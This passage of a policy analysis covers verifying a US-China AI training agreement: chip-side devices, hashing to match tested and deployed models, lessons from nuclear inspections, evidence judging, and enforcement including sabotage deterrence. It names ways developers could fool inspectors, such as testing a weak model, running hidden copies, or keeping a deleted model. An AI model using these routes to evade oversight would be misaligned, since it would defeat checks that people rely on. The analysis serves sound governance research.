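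The most informative network taps would be hard to build because the fastest links between AI chips use proprietary hardware, some of it packaged with the chip. The manufacturers would have to redesign this hardware to accommodate taps. Taps farther from the chips would capture only part of the traffic.

Researchers have also proposed placing a small secure processor next to each AI chip and sealing both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody opens it. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. This design is one form of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees that others have proposed for checking a chip's location. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such devices would generally take two to five years, and that one particular version would take less than two years to design and test. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for research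 on these devices.

Some versions could also stop a chip from doing unapproved work. A government might welcome that in a rival's data centers but is unlikely to want it in its own, because whoever controlled the approvals could shut down its AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone could block a chip, or letting the inspector see each approval without being able to refuse it.

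External devices look like the better choice for an agreement in the next few years. Secure chips could gradually replace them as companies make their usual hardware purchases.

### Tying a test result to the deployed model

Some agreements might limit what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. Suppose a developer may release a model only if it scores below a certain level on a test of knowledge about biological weapons. The developer could submit a weak model for the test and release a stronger one, so an inspector needs to know that the released model is the one that was tested.

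Scher and Thiergart describe a method that uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs only approved code and keeps its contents secret from the computer's owner.

1. The developer and the inspector approve the test program. The developer loads its model into the protected environment, and the inspector loads the test questions.
2. The environment hashes the model's weights and the code that runs it. The chip signs the hash with its private key.
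3. The test runs. The inspector receives the score and the signed hash but not the weights, and the developer does not see the questions.
4. After release, the computers that serve the public produce a signed hash in the same way, and the inspector compares the two.

An inspector could also re-run the last part of the declared training run and hash the resulting weights, to confirm that the tested model came from that run.

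The hash has to cover the code as well as the weights, because a developer could change the instructions or filters around the weights without changing the weights themselves. But developers often make small changes to a model between outside testing and release, and any change produces a new hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping secure records of every change, which could show that the released model differed only slightly from the tested one. Negotiators would still have to decide how much change requires a new test.

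Matching hashes on one computer also don't show which model other computers are running. A developer could run the tested model for the public and a more dangerous version for itself. The inspector needs to know about every copy, which would be easiest if the developer kept the weights in a few closely monitored data centers. As a simpler but weaker check, the inspector could repeat the test on the public service and see whether the scores were similar.

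Scher and Thiergart consider the basic method almost solved in principle, and estimate that a working version would take one to four years. But the hardware may not be good enough. In late 2024, Nvidia's protected environment for the H100 worked only with a single GPU, and leading models need many. The protected environment might also fail against a government with physical access to the chips, as might the keys behind location checks.

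None of this makes the test itself better at ruling out dangerous abilities. In March 2026 MIRI wrote that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. For now, an inspector could do more to show that a developer had tested the right model than that the model was safe.

### How soon the methods could be ready

Most of the development estimates come from Scher and Thiergart, who first published them in November 2024. The traffic hashing estimate comes from Cankaya and colleagues and covers only a demonstration device.

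| Method | Evidence so far | Estimated development time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow connections between pods | Proposal using existing equipment | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Proposal | Under 1 year |
| Power and traffic patterns | Successful laboratory classification of computing jobs | Under 2 years |
| Hashing all traffic | Software simulation at 39 megabits per second | A few months for a small team |
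| Matching tested and deployed models | Limited commercial technology | 1–4 years |
| Re-running training segments | Limited laboratory tests | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Proposal | 2–5 years |
| Enclosures against unintended signals | Study of published research | None given |

The estimate for compute accounting looks optimistic. Baker and colleagues later listed estimating a job's efficiency and power use among the problems still unsolved. Accounting also relies on re-running declared work to confirm it, a method that may take up to five years to develop.

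None of the table's sources reports a field trial. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with small pilots, perhaps with companies that volunteer, then paying leading security experts to attack the designs before mass production. A pilot need not be expensive, because Cankaya and colleagues say that one server running a model, one gateway device and one verification server would be enough to represent a much larger site.

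Governments that wanted to verify a limit within a year could make up for much of the missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors who live at the data center, read the code as it runs and have only limited contact with their own country. This would require almost no new equipment, but it would expose some of a government's most valuable secrets.

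## Agreeing on inspections and judging ambiguous evidence

Governments argued over how much access to give inspectors long before anyone proposed inspecting data centers. In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited the sites of a few unexplained tremors. The Soviet Union offered to accept up to three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States asked for seven.

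American officials had once wanted far more inspections. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the number from about 100 a year in a 1959 discussion to 20 in 1960. Twenty inspections would have covered a fifth of the larger tremors the Americans expected they could not identify. Later research justified some of the reduction by showing that they had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. By 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out.

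A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said the United States might accept two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Each leader therefore thought he had made a concession that the other had not matched.

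Better science could have narrowed the argument but not settled it. Suppose 100 unidentified tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose where to go at random. Three inspections have a 14 percent chance of covering the site of at least one test, seven have a 31 percent chance, and 20 have a 68 percent chance. Inspectors with good intelligence would do better, but they might visit the right place and find nothing. No calculation can show whether a 31 percent risk of exposure would deter the Soviet Union or, if it would not, how much a few secret tests would matter.

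U.S. officials disagreed with one another about both questions. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted some risk of cheating because he thought a world without a treaty was more dangerous. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distrusted the proposed verification and wanted to keep testing anyway. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes the quotas of three and seven inspections as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. American negotiators had earlier rejected any quota "based on a purely political decision" in a background paper, apparently from 1960, held in the online archive of the human rights group ICAAD.

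Khrushchev also wanted to agree on the number of inspections before working out procedures, while the West wanted to settle the procedures first. In a joint letter that April, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan suggested a quota covering several years, so that inspectors could make more visits in a suspicious year and fewer in a quiet one. But on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks, and the negotiators turned to a treaty that left out underground tests.

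### Why inspections can prevent a deal

The Soviet resistance came partly from fear that inspectors would expose the country's military weakness. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a general theory around this kind of fear. They try to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons, even though weapons are expensive and rivals should usually be able to find limits that leave both better off. Fear of cheating is not a sufficient explanation, because a government could let in enough inspectors to prove that it was complying.

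In the model, one state can secretly arm. The other monitors it and can respond by attacking or arming too. A deal has to meet two requirements.

The first is transparency. The monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other prefers to comply. If we ignore the discount that the model applies to future benefits, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period.
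- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the benefit that the deal creates, which a cheat would lose.
- G is what the cheat would gain from the new weapons.
- k is the cost of trying to build them.

The left side is a cheat's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. If λ is 0.2, S is 15, G is 50 and k is 1, the expected gain is 9 and τ must be at least 0.5 for the deal to hold. Monitoring must be closer when the weapons are worth more to the cheat. If they were worth 60, for example, τ would have to be at least about 0.67.

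The second requirement, security, is that inspectors must not learn so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack or outbuild its rival than keep the deal. Suppose that any inspections with more than a 40 percent chance of detecting cheating would also reveal how to get past the other side's air defenses. Deterring cheating would take at least a 50 percent chance of detection, so no set of inspections would meet both requirements, and both states would go on arming.

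In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and even if detection was imperfect. Coe and Vaynman then compare the theory with what governments did.

| Case | Could a rival check without inspections? | What inspections would have exposed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes; shipyards built them slowly and in the open | Not an issue | Limits without inspections |
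| Armies and air forces between the world wars | No; civilians and civilian aircraft could switch to military use | How poorly Britain had prepared for war | No limits |
| Missiles in fixed silos, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Not an issue | Limits without inspections |
| Mobile intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | No | Little, after negotiators redesigned the inspections | A ban with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programs, 1991–2003 | No | How to find and overthrow Saddam Hussein | No lasting deal, and war |

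Iraq is the most troubling case because it kept obstructing inspectors even after suspending its banned weapons programs by 1996. The office responsible for hiding the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even when he had no weapons to hide.

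The 1987 treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. Negotiators eventually agreed on narrower visits. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor checked whether each missile leaving was the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

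Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in very costly rivalries, but it was not necessarily the main reason each negotiation failed. In 1963, for example, American generals had their own reasons to oppose a ban. Leaders can also misjudge the danger of inspections. By Coe and Vaynman's account, Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to inspections after concluding that the military was mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

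The model also starts with two governments that would both gain from a deal. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that rivals must be open to a deal before the design of verification matters. Washington and Beijing are not yet open to a deal on limiting AI training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft does not yet exist.

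### Can technology hide the secrets and show the compliance?

Rivals can see a large data center from outside, as they can a warship, but they can't see what its chips are doing, just as they couldn't see the work inside a 1930s aircraft factory. The same cluster may serve a chatbot, a secret military project and an intelligence agency, so an inspector checking one training run could learn about all of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this mixture of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Fermenters used for biological weapons, unlike silo missiles, are hard to tell apart from civilian equipment.

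Supporters of the new technical checks believe these checks can reduce the conflict. For example, repeating part of a training run in a trusted cluster would reassure the inspector without revealing the model. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would raise the chance of detection while the inspector still learned little of military value, much as with the missile sensor.

War on the Rocks replies that better analysis also extracts more secrets from harmless-looking reports. A series of reports on total computing could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine such data with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power use, or keep it for years and analyze it again with better AI.

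How much a rival could learn depends on what the inspector receives. If 50 data centers each report "within the limit" or "not within the limit" every three months, a rival gets 200 answers a year, nearly all of them the same, and could infer very little from them. Hourly figures would give it 438,000 numbers a year, from which it could well work out when a laboratory started and stopped its largest runs. Negotiators can therefore limit much of the leakage by asking for less detailed and less frequent reports, though infrequent reports would delay the discovery of a violation.

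Privacy-preserving technology looks most useful for routine monitoring and much less useful in a dispute. Once a report raises suspicion, the inspector needs detailed records or a visit, and the operator has to explain activity it would have preferred to keep private. An honest operator might refuse for the same reason Saddam did.

War on the Rocks proposes that the inspected side be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, a requirement it calls "filterability". It describes the idea that anyone could achieve this against a determined government as conjecture.

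### How nuclear inspectors work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the agency's three sources of information: what a government reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news articles and scientific papers. Analysts compare all three and reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year.

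A government starts by declaring its nuclear material. Each facility lists the type, quantity, form and location of what it holds, and the agency checks whether the amounts add up:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the amount of nuclear material a plant records and the amount inspectors measure is rarely exactly zero. A plant that processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1 percent, could show a discrepancy of 80 kilograms even if none had been stolen. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them individually.

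Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras and seals. A seal on a storage container shows the next inspector whether anyone has opened it, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. In countries that have accepted an additional agreement, inspectors can also visit other parts of a declared site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with cotton swabs. Tiny particles on the swabs can reveal work that took place years earlier.

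In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but particles in the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had strong evidence that the declaration was false but could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had.

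Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries inspected each other instead of relying on an agency. They exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and bases twice a year, gave each missile an identifying number and notified each other when weapons moved. Each could make up to 18 visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other sites.

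At a missile base, the Russian or American hosts told inspectors from the other country how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened it but kept the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Because the hosts did not know in advance which missile would be chosen, they risked being caught if they declared false numbers.

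Disagreements went to a joint commission that met in private and had no power to impose a decision. For example, the United States said it had converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they no longer counted under the treaty, but from 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm the conversions were permanent. The United States insisted that it had complied, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

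Inspections under New START stopped almost six years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. A government can therefore end years of successful inspections by refusing to admit inspectors, even if it hasn't hidden any missiles.

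### Which IAEA tools carry over to AI

Krawec assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools and discusses three in detail.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database of public information | A shared collection of news, patents, research and shipping records about AI | High; researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports by governments | Developers publish more about computing use, incidents and outside audits | Medium; it depends on companies' willingness |
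| Itemized inventory of nuclear material | A confidential list of the chips, servers and network equipment at a data center | Low; it needs a central body that can demand the list |

The IAEA's database collects new material twice a day and tags it by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each item, which takes them five minutes to an hour a day. A similar database for AI would be cheap and useful, and Epoch AI's catalog of data centers already serves part of that purpose.

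These ratings mainly reflect how easily somebody could start, rather than how much the tool would prove. A database of public information cannot show what a data center is computing, and an inspector would first need the inventory, which Krawec rates lowest. Her rating may also be too pessimistic for a deal between two countries, since the United States and Russia exchanged detailed weapons lists for years without a central agency.

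Many IAEA tools depend on measuring nuclear material and have no close AI equivalent. The most important of these is swab sampling, which can detect past plutonium work because such work leaves particles that are very hard to remove completely. A finished computation may leave no trace once the operator deletes the files, so inspectors who arrive two years after a concealed training run may find nothing. An AI agreement therefore needs, from the day it begins, records that the operator cannot change.

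Seals would work better on hardware that nobody needs to touch, such as an unused cable port or a rack of chips in storage. They are less practical on running equipment, because technicians in a large cluster may need to replace or reconnect parts several times a day.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose a monitoring system checks 1,000 data centers, 20 of which (2 percent) are breaking the rules. The system raises an alarm at 90 percent of the violators and, by mistake, at 5 percent of the others. It flags 18 violators and 49 honest sites, so the chance that any one alarm is real is:

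18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27 percent

A site flagged by a system described as "90 percent accurate" would probably be innocent, because honest sites are so much more common than cheating ones. An official who heard that figure might wrongly assume that the site was almost certainly cheating.

A second check helps a lot if it is independent, meaning that whatever caused an error in the first check does not make the second more likely to be wrong. The table assumes that both checks are equally accurate.

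| Evidence | Violators | Honest sites | Chance of a real violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One alarm | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Alarms from both checks | 16.2 | 2.45 | 87% |
| Alarm from the first, nothing from the second | 1.8 | 46.55 | 4% |

In practice, checks often share a weakness. A cooling test could cause both a power meter and a heat sensor to falsely indicate a training run. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, two alarms would imply only a 40 percent chance of a violation. A power reading and an employee's testimony would usually be better evidence than two power readings.

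The result also depends on the starting estimate, and there is no record of past AI treaties on which to base one. After a single alarm, an American analyst who had thought there was a 20 percent chance that China was cheating would raise that estimate to 82 percent, while a Chinese analyst who had started at 0.2 percent would raise it to about 3 percent. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly, but they would move closer together if they had agreed beforehand on how often each check gives a false alarm and how many alarms should lead to a visit.

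This is partly what went wrong with Iraq, where American officials saw obstruction as a sign of guilt. If guilty governments obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time and innocent ones almost never do, obstruction is very strong evidence of guilt. But if an innocent government that fears a coup would obstruct them 60 percent of the time, obstruction raises the probability of guilt only from 50 to 60 percent.

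False alarms can also use up a quota. If inspectors check 50 honest data centers every month with a 5 percent false alarm rate, they will get about 30 false alarms a year. With seven visits, they could investigate fewer than a quarter of them. Requiring two independent alarms would cut the number to one or two a year, but it would also reduce the share of violators caught from 90 percent to 81 percent.

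Coe and Vaynman's main model leaves out false alarms. They say that a modest rate would not change their results much, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because a government has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway.

### Who should judge the evidence

The simplest arrangement is for each government to judge the other. It needs no new institution, and a government can use secret intelligence without revealing it. But a rival will rarely accept its conclusion, and the judging government may have other interests at stake. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, says Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. That may sometimes be true, but in January 2023 the US government publicly declared that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections.

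A joint commission gives both sides a private place to ask for explanations, which works well for misunderstandings and technical faults. But it can deadlock, as the dispute over the converted bombers showed. War on the Rocks suggests a jointly run technical secretariat that would compare computing records with chip inventories and request access when they did not match. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Such a secretariat seems the most realistic body for a US-China agreement, provided neither side could stop its staff from reporting what they found.

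An international agency would look more neutral and could include the other countries where chips are made or used. The IAEA's inspectors report facts, and a board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken its obligations. That separation is worth copying, although board members also vote with their alliances in mind. An agency must also protect the secrets it learns. The CIA reportedly used UNSCOM, the United Nations inspection body in Iraq, to gather intelligence, which will give China a reason to doubt any similar body with American staff.

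Creating an agency would take years, so Krawec suggests starting with an international research program on AI verification, possibly under an OECD partnership on AI. China does not belong to the OECD, so a program run jointly with China from the start would probably have a better chance of producing methods that China would accept.

The agreement should not require proof of a violation before an inspection, because an inspection is often the only way to get proof. In the early test-ban talks, the Soviets wanted a veto over each inspection. In 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed quota of inspections instead, so that nobody would have to vote on individual cases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No country has ever requested one,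 so the rule remains untested.

Some specialists think it is too early to plan such bodies. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid anything like arms control. Unofficial groups could still do some of the preparation. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 expert dialogues between China and the West. One of them could give American and Chinese analysts the same invented data center records, with a few hidden violations, and see whether the two groups flagged the same sites.

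## Responding to a violation

Once inspectors have shown that a country broke the rules, somebody has to stop it or make it regret cheating. Fred Ikle, an analyst at RAND, thought arms control experts neglected this part of the problem. In a 1961 article quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), he wrote that "detecting violations is not enough" if the violator still comes out ahead. Ikle's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) lists four things a violator might fear: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps that restore the balance, and anything harsher.

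Suppose a secret training run is worth 50 units to a government and the penalty for it is 80. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding the run and the other side always responds, the expected penalty is 72, which is more than the run is worth. If the other side responds promptly only half the time, the expected penalty falls to 36. Even perfect detection would raise it only to 40, so better sensors cannot make up for the other side being slow or reluctant to respond.

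### Seven possible responses

The times below are rough, because they depend on how much the parties have agreed beforehand.

| Response | Who can impose it | How fast | Cost to the party imposing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private query | Any party | Hours to days | Warns a guilty operator, who may destroy evidence |
| Demanded inspection | A party or agency with a treaty right to one | Days, if the treaty sets a deadline | Uses up a quota and hints at what intelligence agencies know |
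| Public finding | A government or joint body | Weeks to months | May expose sources, and makes a quiet settlement harder |
| Matching withdrawal | Any party | At once from a declaration; often months from a treaty | Ends the limits and usually the inspections |
| Loss of chips or cloud access | Governments of the countries where suppliers and cloud companies are based | Hours for a cloud account; months or years for chips to matter | Lost sales, and a customer with more reason to build its own industry |
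| Sanctions | A government, a group of allies or the UN Security Council | Days to impose, months or years to hurt | Lost trade and possible retaliation |
| Sabotage or force | A state with the means | Hours to carry out, perhaps months to prepare | Retaliation, and in the worst case war |

The Security Council is a poor choice for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because either could veto sanctions against itself.

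### Five years of accusations over the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). Russia later developed a cruise missile, the 9M729, which the United States said broke the ban.

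The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the American account of how Russia disguised the 9M729 missile. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested at longer ranges from a fixed launcher. Russia tested the 9M729 that way to well over 500 kilometers, then fired it from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

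| Date | American response | What it achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Raised its concerns in private | Russia denied any violation |
| July 2014 | Announced the violation without describing the missile | Russia kept denying it, and finished the flight tests by 2015 |
| October 2016 | Called a meeting of the treaty's commission | The two sides met in mid-November but made no progress |
| Late 2017 | Published the missile's name, began research on an American one and announced economic measures | Russia admitted that the missile existed but not that it could fly too far |
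| December 2018 | Gave Russia 60 days to comply | Russia offered to display the missile; the United States wanted it destroyed |
| February 2019 | Suspended the treaty and gave six months' notice | Russia suspended it too, and the treaty ended on 2 August |

None of these steps brought Russia back into compliance, and it continued to develop and deploy the missile, according to NATO (2019). Leaving the treaty let the United States reduce its disadvantage by building similar missiles, but it also freed Russia from the limit. The withdrawal was only partly a response to the violation, because President Trump also wanted to leave on the grounds that the treaty did not bind China.

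The United States was under little pressure to respond quickly. James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, said the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage, and Obama administration officials still thought the treaty was worth keeping. A government that feared a decisive AI breakthrough would be less patient.

### Iran and the 30-day clock

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. Russia or China could have vetoed any later attempt to bring back the UN sanctions, so the negotiators made the sanctions return by default. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a party to the deal could report that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would then "snap back" after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto. The country that complained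 could also call off the process within the 30 days by reporting that the parties had resolved the issue (Skadden, *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’*, 2025).

Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay their return if Iran committed to resuming talks with the United States, meeting its inspection obligations and dealing with its highly enriched uranium. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September. They included an arms embargo, a ban on enriching uranium, and asset freezes (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*).

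The 30-day process for restoring sanctions on Iran finished on time, but the Europeans took years to start it. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, the year after the United States left it. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the Europeans probably acted in 2025 because the power to restore the sanctions this way was due to expire on 18 October. The United States had no such deadline for acting on the INF violation.

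Snapback restored the sanctions but did not immediately improve Iran's compliance. Iran said it would suspend a new agreement on IAEA inspections in response, so the penalty could leave inspectors with less information. Russia and China joined Iran in calling snapback an abuse of the Security Council's authority, which gave Russian and Chinese companies less reason to fear the sanctions.

Opponents also pointed to 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback after leaving the deal. Thirteen Council members rejected its notice as invalid, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. An AI agreement should specify whether a country that has stopped complying can still trigger penalties against another, since each side may accuse the other of cheating first.

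### Sixty days to stop a training run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 FLOP and a developer secretly starts one on 32,000 H100s, enough to finish in 90 days. If the other side discovers it on day 30, 60 days remain. With procedures ready, the parties might use them like this:

| Step | Days needed | Day of the run when it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for an explanation and order the operator to keep its records | 3 | 33 |
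| Inspect the site | 7 | 40 |
| Compare the evidence | 10 | 50 |
| Decide what to do | 5 | 55 |
| Shut down the run and confirm that it has stopped | 5 | 60 |

This schedule leaves 30 days to spare, but a single dispute over access could use them up. If the discovery came on day 75 instead, the run would finish during the evidence review.

The procedures in the two historical cases would have been too slow to stop a 90-day training run. A 30-day snapback clock started on day 30 would restore sanctions on day 60, and the developer could still finish the run before they had much effect. The 60-day INF ultimatum would expire on day 90, just as training ended, and six months' notice of withdrawal would then last until about day 270. Five years passed between the public accusation against Russia and the end of the treaty, which is enough time for 20 consecutive runs of this length.

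If the response comes late, a violation is also harder to reverse for AI than for missiles or uranium. Inspectors can watch a country destroy a missile, and they can weigh uranium. But a 10-gigabit connection can copy a trillion-parameter model in less than half an hour, so a government could delete the model in front of inspectors and keep another copy, and nobody could prove that it had. Even if the run were stopped on day 60, the developer would still have a checkpoint with two-thirds of the training done and could finish the rest later on other chips.

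Negotiators could borrow the main idea of snapback by making a pause the default. If two independent checks flagged suspicious activity at a cluster, the operator would have to explain it within, say, ten days or pause the cluster. The accuser would not have to prove a violation first.

Pausing a site over a false alarm would cost an honest operator money, though perhaps not very much. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing 32,000 H100s for ten days would cost about $15 million. The accusing government could pay this if the accusation turned out to be false, which would also discourage careless accusations. A government that had ordered the secret run might refuse to pause, but that would be a clear breach, and the other side would know about it within days.

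### What cutting off chips can and cannot do

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years. But cutting off new chips would not stop the run in the example, because all 32,000 chips are already installed. At the 0.45 percent annual replacement rate found at one American supercomputing center, the cluster would lose only about 144 chips a year.

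A country cut off from foreign chips falls behind slowly. Suppose it has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and can add no more, while everyone else's total doubles each year. After two years its share is about 6 percent. If its own factories increase its stock by half each year, its share falls only to about 12 percent, and if they double it each year, its share does not fall. China's domestic chip production therefore weakens the threat of a cut-off every year, even if its chips remain inferior.

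The United States would struggle to threaten China with a cutoff of advanced chips, because it already withholds its most advanced ones. To have something to take away, it would first have to allow sales as part of an agreement, with licenses that lapsed automatically after a violation. This would resemble snapback sanctions, but any chips delivered before the violation would stay in China.

Cutting off cloud access works much faster, because a provider can close an account within hours and immediately stop the computation. But this affects only rented chips, and a government planning to cheat would probably use its own. China cannot use either threat against the United States, which does not depend on Chinese AI chips or cloud companies. China would need other leverage, such as its control of rare earths.

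### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Sabotage is one of the few responses that could disrupt a training run within 60 days without the other government's cooperation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to prevent dangerous AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked.

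Some argue that the threat of sabotage would deter states from trying to build superintelligence. A state that alone had superintelligence might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger them all. Rivals would therefore sabotage a project that seemed close to succeeding, and if every government expected this, none would make the attempt.

The attacks would escalate in stages. A state might begin by secretly sabotaging a training run, then turn to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only if those failed. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to discuss what would provoke an attack, build data centers far from cities, and develop ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

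**Detection.** A government has to recognize a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American officials take a Chinese stockpile of chips as a sign of a race to superintelligence when China is preparing a national cloud service. They could also miss a real breakthrough, as many American officials failed to foresee DeepSeek's R1 model. If progress were very fast, a warning might come too late, and each side would be tempted to attack first.

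Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They say most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet see. The objection is convincing for the early stages, when mistakes would be most likely.

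**Escalation.** An attack on a data center could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might not dare to carry out a threatened attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes an earlier paper he wrote with two RAND colleagues, which warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

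Better security could make escalation more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They think a state that took such measures anyway, while refusing to negotiate, would reveal hostile intentions.

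A rival could mistake good security for preparations to dominate the world. AI companies have promised governments that they will protect model weights from thieves, and many of the same precautions would also keep out saboteurs.

**Red lines.** Hendrycks has suggested that thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help would be one clear reason to attack. MIRI answers that developers may automate their research gradually, so no single step would seem to justify an attack. It also thinks waiting until such systems are in use would leave almost no margin for error.

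Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. They point out that the United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has taken down its power grid. This comparison gives limited support to their argument, because an attack that blacks out a country is obvious when it happens, while a laboratory where AI does 90 percent of the research may look much like one where AI does all of it.

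Even a successful attack might not stop the project. MIRI notes that developers can return to an earlier checkpoint, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still be useful if it slowed a project and forced its owners to spend money on defense. They are right that delay has value, since in the 90-day example a 20-day setback would give diplomats 80 days instead of 60.

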